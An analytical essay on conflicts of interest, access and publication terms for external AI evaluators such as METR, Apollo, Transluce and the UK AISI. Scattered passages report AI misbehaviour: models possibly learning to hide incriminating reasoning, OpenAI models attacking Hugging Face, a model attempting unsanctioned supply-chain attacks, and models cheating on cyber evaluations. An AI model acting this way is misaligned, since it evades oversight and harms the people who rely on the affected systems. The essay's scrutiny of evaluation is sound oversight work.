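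| Transluce | Unclear | A report's co-author had consulted for OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Unclear | Works with both OpenAI and Anthropic |

The clearest case of a company paying its own evaluator is Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's criteria for independence, listed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include holding no shares in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Accenture can probably meet the second condition, because it takes in about $70 billion a year and could easily do without the fee.

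Accenture's wider business with Anthropic creates a bigger conflict of interest. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude in client work. A finding that Claude is dangerous would hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend. The SEC would not let an accounting firm audit a business partner like this.

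Apollo Research charges the companies it tests, and argues that it should. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and urges the field to model itself on larger, established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, which matches the rule for auditors. It also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. The published norms don't mention job negotiations or product sales, but Apollo says these norms are only some of the details of its policy.

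Apollo's monitoring software could help or harm its independence, depending on who buys it. Sales to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less reliant on a handful of AI developers. Sales to a developer that it also evaluates would give it a second contract it could lose, and it might judge safeguards that include its own product. For much the same reason, the SEC bans auditors from designing a client's financial systems.

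Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic kept its shares, it part-owns a firm that is judging its main competitor. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a product but not vote on recommendations that affect it. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire would give Goodfire the opposite incentive, since owners who hope to sell a firm to OpenAI have reason not to offend it.

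Luke Hewitt co-wrote a report by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, on how models behave with users in mental distress. He had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion and contributed to the safety document for GPT-4o, one of the models the report evaluated. For SecureBio, the important unknown is whether OpenAI or Anthropic pays for its tests. SecureBio got OpenAI to fix a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so it was willing to deliver bad news in that case. But a company has good reason to welcome such news while it can still fix the problem quietly.

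METR accepts no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and its listed donors include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. Barnes, METR's founder, described a looser rule in an earlier fundraising post, writing that METR was open to donations from lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She offered this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

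METR still gets free use of the companies' models, which was her other example. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and METR says it receives "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free access for evaluations resembles a company opening its books to an auditor, which would not normally count as a gift. But Barnes wrote that several companies also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating any particular model. Without that access, METR would have to pay or do less research, so the gift rules for auditors would probably forbid it.

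### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, that its money was not truly separate from Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked.

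Gyges considered the social ties the most serious problem, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant would generally have a conflict after living with or dating the people under audit. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two partners who had grown too close to clients, one of them through a romance with a client's chief accounting officer. METR's disclosure does not go that far, and "strong social ties" may mean only friendship, which auditors' rules do not ban outright.

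Marriage is a closer tie, and METR's defence in the known cases depends on when the ties existed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's thresholds in February 2026, was once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and is no longer affiliated with METR. His past role is awkward, but it gives him no present say over METR's findings.

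In the other case, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator's spouse was not on the board during the investigation, but an auditor in that position could not audit OpenAI from then on.

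Job moves are harder to defend. METR fills in a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The checklist asks whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator can truthfully answer no while discussing a job with the company or just after leaving it. METR answered no for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

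METR had disclosed the job talks, but an auditor in the same position would have had to withdraw from the work. The study also came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the findings could affect the value of any shares offered with the job.

People move in the other direction too. Curi noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Tom Cunningham also went to METR, from OpenAI, and METR credits him in a risk report that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman complains that Cunningham's earlier job does not appear in the report's checklist. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would have covered Cunningham's earlier job and required almost no effort from METR.

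AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models. Much of this is true. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. A ban on everyone with friends or former colleagues at Anthropic would leave few people able to check its claims about automated research, but evaluators can still take one person with a pending job offer off one assessment.

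Removing evaluators who have conflicts of interest is easier in a big organisation. Gyges put METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and suggested that only a handful work directly on evaluations. That is an exaggeration, since METR names 27 technical staff on its website, and Anthropic has given six of METR's people employee-like access. But the figures support Gyges's main point that METR has far fewer people than Anthropic. Six people cannot follow most of what thousands do, and they have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look. Removing one of the six because of a conflict would cut the team by a sixth.

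*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict policy. Staff are to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is close to the SEC's general test, and both can cover friendships as well as money. The main difference is that an accounting firm answers to a regulator that can punish it for misapplying the test, whereas METR answers mostly to its readers.

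### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Gyges also argued that some of METR's money comes indirectly from people who profit when Anthropic does. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money behind Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky used to run, paid about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off the next year. Gyges wrote that METR more recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded.

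The early links in this chain are well documented, but the RAND link is the weakest. RAND and METR work together on Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. But METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) attributes about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, to the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many donors. RAND's *Canary* names the same funder and adds that RAND's discretionary funds and partners support related research. Neither account mentions Coefficient Giving. The $10 million may be a separate grant, so these accounts do not refute Gyges's suspicion that its funder had always meant it for METR, though Gyges conceded being unable to prove this.

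METR's list of donors reveals more direct ties than the ones Gyges traced. It includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. If Tallinn and Schmidt kept their shares, two people whose money supports METR also have a direct stake in Anthropic's success.

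How much this matters depends on whether donors can reward or punish METR for a finding. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, made the boldest version of the claim in a social media post (Bass 2026). He put the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and concluded that METR could not risk disrupting that growth. On those figures, a METR report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million, over seven times the grant that Gyges described. A foundation that cared only about its investments would therefore have good reason to want gentle reports.

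However, METR would not bear that loss. It owns none of those shares and has many other donors, including some with no obvious stake in Anthropic, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend their foundation's gains on themselves, and they fund work on AI risk because they think AI could be very dangerous. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong in any ordinary sense. The more plausible worry is that METR's staff know who supports their whole field and prefer not to displease those people.

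This worry is likely to grow, because in a few years a large part of the money for checking AI companies could come from fortunes made at those companies. Semafor cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the main channels for them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes charities preparing for gifts from the company's staff. METR's ban covers gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but it does not obviously cover money that an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, or a gift from someone who has left Anthropic but kept the shares.

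### The charge that donors reward alarm

Other critics fear that METR will exaggerate danger. Curi reported that people have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's donors have spent heavily on reducing AI risk. Donors who think AI may be catastrophic want to fund groups that can detect the danger. If an evaluator kept finding no danger, its work would look less necessary, and its donors might move on to another problem.

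Self-selection could have the same effect without any pressure from donors. METR describes its purpose as helping the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and says humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Few people who reject this view would join METR. Those who hold it may read ambiguous evidence as more alarming than a neutral expert would.

METR's published results do not fit well with the charge that it depends on spreading alarm. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, which was about the least alarming result possible. It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, first for Claude Opus 4.6 and again for the models of July 2026. An evaluator that depended on alarm would be unlikely to publish these conclusions, though it might do so occasionally to seem credible.

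Bass combines the two charges. He argues that the donors who pay for METR also pay for journalism about AI catastrophe, through groups such as the Tarbell Center, and so promote both the problem and the solution. In his account, alarm makes Anthropic's models look powerful, which raises the value of the shares and leaves more money for spreading alarm. This theory fits almost any report METR could write, because Bass could say that a reassuring report protects Anthropic and a frightening one advertises it.

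### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has publicly embarrassed Anthropic, which is evidence against the simpler, more testable charge of capture, that METR goes easy on the company. It publicly criticised Anthropic's case for its verdict on Opus 4.6, including the staff survey. It later dropped its objection about the missing survey answer from an updated review, but published the original alongside the update, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could still see the objection (METR, 2026). In August, it said publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not crossed.

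The August disagreement is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may welcome news that its models are speeding up research. It would suit the company to have an evaluator say that the models may be more capable than Anthropic admits but that the catastrophic risk is still low. The criticism of the survey is better evidence, because Anthropic gained nothing from looking careless.

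METR has therefore shown that it will criticise Anthropic's methods and contradict it on how capable its models are. Telling Anthropic that a model was too risky to release, or that its safeguards were inadequate, would do much more harm to the company, and to the job prospects of any METR employee hoping to work there. In both of its reviews of the risk from automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR had its own evidence for that and may have been right, but neither review tested whether it would publish a conclusion that could stop Anthropic from launching a model.

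## Who controls what evaluators may see and publish

A finding that could stop a launch would reach the public only if Anthropic had shown METR the evidence and their agreement let METR publish it. Both conditions depend on Anthropic, even though it doesn't pay METR. Funding its own work doesn't make an evaluator independent of a company, because it still needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records of how the model was trained.

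The AI company decides which models and documents the evaluator may see, which staff it may talk to, how long it may stay and what it must leave out of its report. These choices can change what the public hears without anyone lying. If an evaluator may publish results only on released models, it can truthfully report that those models look safe while the company's staff use a more dangerous unreleased one.

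Cuts to a report can mislead in the same way. Suppose an evaluator has seven alarming findings and three reassuring ones, and warns that a model is dangerous. The company removes six of the alarming findings because they contain trade secrets. Readers then see one alarming finding and three reassuring ones, so the warning looks unsupported, even if the company had a sound reason for every cut. The right to disclose redactions is therefore important, because the evaluator can partly correct this impression if it is allowed to say that it had more evidence.

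Gyges complains that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and the same complaint applies to any evaluator that works by invitation. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, though, because Amodei, its chief executive, has publicly promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic could more easily refuse a request for documents or invite a different evaluator next time. Amodei's pledge mentions METR only as an example, so Anthropic could replace METR without breaking it.

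### From private pilots to redaction-only terms

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It later wrote that nobody should consider this work an audit of either model, and called it "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Nobody formally expected METR's results to affect the decision to release. METR also could not give GPT-4 extra training for particular tasks, and it never saw the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses.

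OpenAI has since described its outside testing from GPT-4 onwards as "independent evaluations on early model checkpoints". To its credit, it listed the main limits on access in the document it published with GPT-4. But under the terms of the testing, METR would have had to stay silent whatever it had found.

Anthropic gave METR much more information in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It also shared an internal critique of the draft and asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR thought the redactions were small and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about differences between models, and Anthropic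 did.

The access also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

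METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions, in case those answers misrepresented anything. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it could not publish the company's answers to its checklist of assumptions.

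A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read the review before publication. METR had "an informal understanding" that Anthropic would use this right to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing, but an informal understanding would have given METR little protection if the company had disliked the conclusions.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of the report and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's next review covered the risk of the same model automating research, and its terms let Anthropic veto publication. METR explained that the two sides were still piloting the process. It received Anthropic's supporting document on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May. Anthropic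 did not use the veto or redact anything, although METR had written that the company's evidence was inadequate.

Anthropic did not block METR's review, but METR knew while writing it that Anthropic could, and outsiders cannot tell whether this softened any of the wording. The published criticism was blunt, however. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. This made the review much harder to suppress than a secret one, because people would probably have noticed if it had not appeared.

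METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with four companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Any company could withdraw, and one with bad results would have had the most reason to do so. METR wrote the public report itself and sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, not for their approval.

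METR said in its May review that it wanted future companies to have only the right to redact confidential material. Its two November publications on Anthropic had such terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had set out this approach in October.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's access for METR

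By September 2026 the companies were promising evaluators much closer access. Amodei's pledge committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" without waiting for other companies. As Gyges quotes the pledge, evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

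The pledges followed the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside tests, run shortly before release, could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, or from gaps in how it supervises them. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't detect either. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incident supports it.

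On 15 October, about a month after the pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working with employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports, but it can require redactions.

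This broadly matches what Amodei promised on access. But the six-person METR team still depends on Anthropic's offices and equipment for its daily work, even though Anthropic's criteria for independence also rule out operational dependence on the company under evaluation. Anthropic has a good security reason for this arrangement, because its most sensitive files would be easier to steal if a small nonprofit held copies. However, Anthropic could cut off most of what METR needs by disabling six accounts.

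Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's freedom to contradict Anthropic is little evidence of what the others may do, which matters when Anthropic cites its evaluators as a group.

### What Anthropic removed in November

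METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first big test of the new terms. METR reported on 5 November that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

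This is a serious reason, because the study concerned the danger that AI progress would become too fast for people to control, and a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But a company that cared only about keeping its lead would want to hide the same details, so the reason doesn't show which motive mattered more. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason for keeping information from the public, saying that some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

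METR added that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and notes elsewhere in the study covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded, which kinds of evidence it relied on and where the gaps are. They can also examine the evidence METR published, such as its estimate from Anthropic's capabilities index. But they can't weigh the missing evidence and perhaps reach a different conclusion. This is a considerable loss because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

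If experts agreed on how to measure these risks, readers could more safely rely on a verdict without seeing the evidence. Two competent accountants who look at the same bank statements should agree on the balance, so the client doesn't need to publish the statements. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how people might lose control of AI is far from such agreement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores on a company's tests may mean only that the company trained the model to do well on them. Cotra concluded that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

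Brinsa's complaint that the public "got the verdict without the evidence" is slightly overstated, since METR published some of its evidence. Anthropic also left in some awkward material that it could have redacted, including the speed-up of 1.97, which made its August statement look too confident. This is evidence that it does not redact things merely because they are embarrassing.

Still, Anthropic's right to redact is very broad. The company presented it in October as a right to require narrow redactions, but METR's description covers "any non-public information", and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic will probably redact more as its models get better at AI research. To show whether a model has crossed the threshold for that capability, an evaluator needs evidence about how the company makes progress, which is what the company most wants to hide from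 its competitors. There are other reasons to keep tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons secret, but those tests need not reveal how the company trains its models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While Anthropic was preparing to give METR access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identified Korbak as the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

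OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and committed a "significant breach of trust". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and its statement did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. The same day, TechCrunch reported that they had addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, and had warned that the dismissals were discouraging safety work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They also denied telling the news site The Information about worries that OpenAI could not monitor its Astra model well enough.

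Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it once she no longer needed it, but they had not.

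Both accounts fit the public facts, and outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing what the three shared or did. OpenAI is entitled to enforce its rules on confidential information, and an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it too much. But if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for telling METR what it needed to know, it punished him for making the investigation work. Either way, colleagues who saw a security guard walk METR's contact out of the building, as Korbak described, would have reason to say less to the next evaluator.

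The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it as one of its embedded evaluators the next month. OpenAI offered much more limited access than Altman had promised, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason.

### OpenAI's four agreements

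OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, using internal tools | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' inner workings during training |
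| Duration | Ongoing, as pledged | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication veto | No | No general veto | No general veto | Only for results on internal-only models | No general veto |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
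| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and whether findings depend on them | Yes, and how they affect conclusions | Unclear | Yes, if they meaningfully affect conclusions | Unclear |

The agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

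Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he agreed that the company had not done what Altman promised.

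OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that plausible but noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. As Anthropic describes it, the accord is easier to satisfy than that pledge, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it access close to an employee's.

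OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. They do not test whether a model has crossed the company's thresholds for biology, hacking or self-improvement. METR, by contrast, examined a threshold directly at Anthropic and publicly disagreed with the company about it.

Within its scope, METR has considerable freedom at OpenAI. It can sample saved versions of the model and records from the training run, and set its own priorities. It has also agreed in outline to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo's access covers "selected" models, so OpenAI has more say over what it sees. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and it is closer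 to consulting than to checking the company's claims on the public's behalf.

#### Conversations with staff

Apollo may talk freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. But employees who aren't on the list can't raise a problem quietly if OpenAI hears about it first, and they may know things that the approved employees don't. Von Arx said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

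Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test for lack of time. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or the test records show it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the records are missing, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

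The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, and a report that repeated office rumours would be unfair to OpenAI and unhelpful to readers. A clear procedure may also help staff avoid unknowingly breaking confidentiality rules. But the rule gives OpenAI control over the evidence that outsiders most need employees for, such as who overruled whom or what the team left undone, because companies often keep no record of such things. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement but would have to guess what it was.

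#### Reporting on unreleased models

Transluce described its terms in the most detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. From early December, those staff can study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

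That protection is useful because a company has a reason to refuse less when it knows readers will see its refusals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Six weeks is short, however, given that METR needed nine to get from the first documents to a published review of one section of one Anthropic report. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

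Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, since the results could reveal what it plans to release next. But the rule withholds findings about the models likely to be most capable, at the time when an early warning would be most useful. It also lets OpenAI keep a bad result out of Transluce's report by not releasing the model. Holding back a dangerous model would usually be the right decision, but the company's own staff could keep using it without the public learning what Transluce had found.

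OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Security researchers commonly wait to publish a flaw so that its owner can fix it before attackers learn about it. The same practice makes sense for a way around a model's safeguards, but less so for a finding that OpenAI's tests are too weak, because outsiders could not do much harm with that knowledge. A finding delayed until after a launch would come too late to affect the decision to launch.

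When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models. The committee is independent of the managers who run OpenAI's launches, so a warning could reach people who have the authority to act on it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and no one outside the organisation can overrule its decision to keep a finding private.

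## Governments' own interests in where a threshold falls

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can pass a law forcing a company to hand over a model or publish a finding, and it doesn't depend on the company's fees. Many people therefore see governments as the natural judges of whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues leaned slightly against letting governments set thresholds alone.

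A government exercises judgment on its citizens' behalf, so on Davis's account it can have a conflict of interest. Its case is unusual because citizens also want jobs, useful technology and a strong defence, so a minister who worries that delaying a model would harm these may be weighing the public's interests properly. The conflict arises when that worry influences the government's judgment of what the model can do, which is a separate question of fact.

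### Five roles and the verdicts they favour

| Role | Verdict it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protector of the public | Crossed, even on uncertain evidence | The government gets the blame for a danger it missed |
| Promoter of a national industry | Not crossed, for its own companies' models | A crossing brings delay and cost |
| Rival of other states | Not crossed at home; unsafe or inferior abroad | Delay could lose the lead, and a bad verdict on a foreign model puts buyers off |
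| Buyer of military and cyber tools | Crossed, if that keeps the model from others; not crossed, if the safeguards would bind the buyer too | It wants strong models with few restrictions |
| Political actor | Whatever suits its donors and voters at the time | It has to win elections |

President Trump openly put rivalry with China first in May 2026, when he cancelled the signing of an executive order on testing frontier models because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that he later signed a revised version. Under the resulting framework, companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, adds that the framework includes a classified threshold, so the public cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

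Early access also benefits the state as a buyer. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help a government repair its own systems, but it can also help its spies as long as nobody else knows about the flaws. An intelligence agency could therefore want thorough testing and very little publication.

AI companies and their executives fund political groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. An official who had to rule on either company's model would know about both gifts, though neither is evidence that anyone bought a ruling.

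The invented example of a $200 million delay can also include a government. Society's bar for declaring a crossing was 2%, because a missed crossing would cost $10 billion. Suppose half of that harm would fall on foreigners and the government counts only the harm at home. Its bar is then 4% ($200 million ÷ $5 billion). If it also believes that the delay would give a rival state an advantage, and counts that as a $300 million loss, its cost of declaring rises to $500 million and its bar to 10%, between society's 2% and the company's 20%. If it counted the loss as $800 million, its bar would equal the company's.

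### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the better claims to neutrality. It sells no models, and taxpayers fund it through its parent department. The government gave its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Britain also has less to lose than America from a delayed model. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its profits go to an American parent company.

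The British government funds AISI and also seeks partnerships and investment from the companies AISI tests. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", and on the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. That July it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered possible investment in British infrastructure. A harsh AISI verdict on a company's model could upset a deal that other officials in the same department are negotiating with that company.

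AISI agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". No British law requires a company to give AISI a model, so AISI depends on companies' permission, much as METR does. Refusing a government is more awkward than refusing a nonprofit, but a company could still send a model late or withhold the records AISI most wants.

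AISI has nevertheless published results unwelcome to its partners. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also tested the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models.

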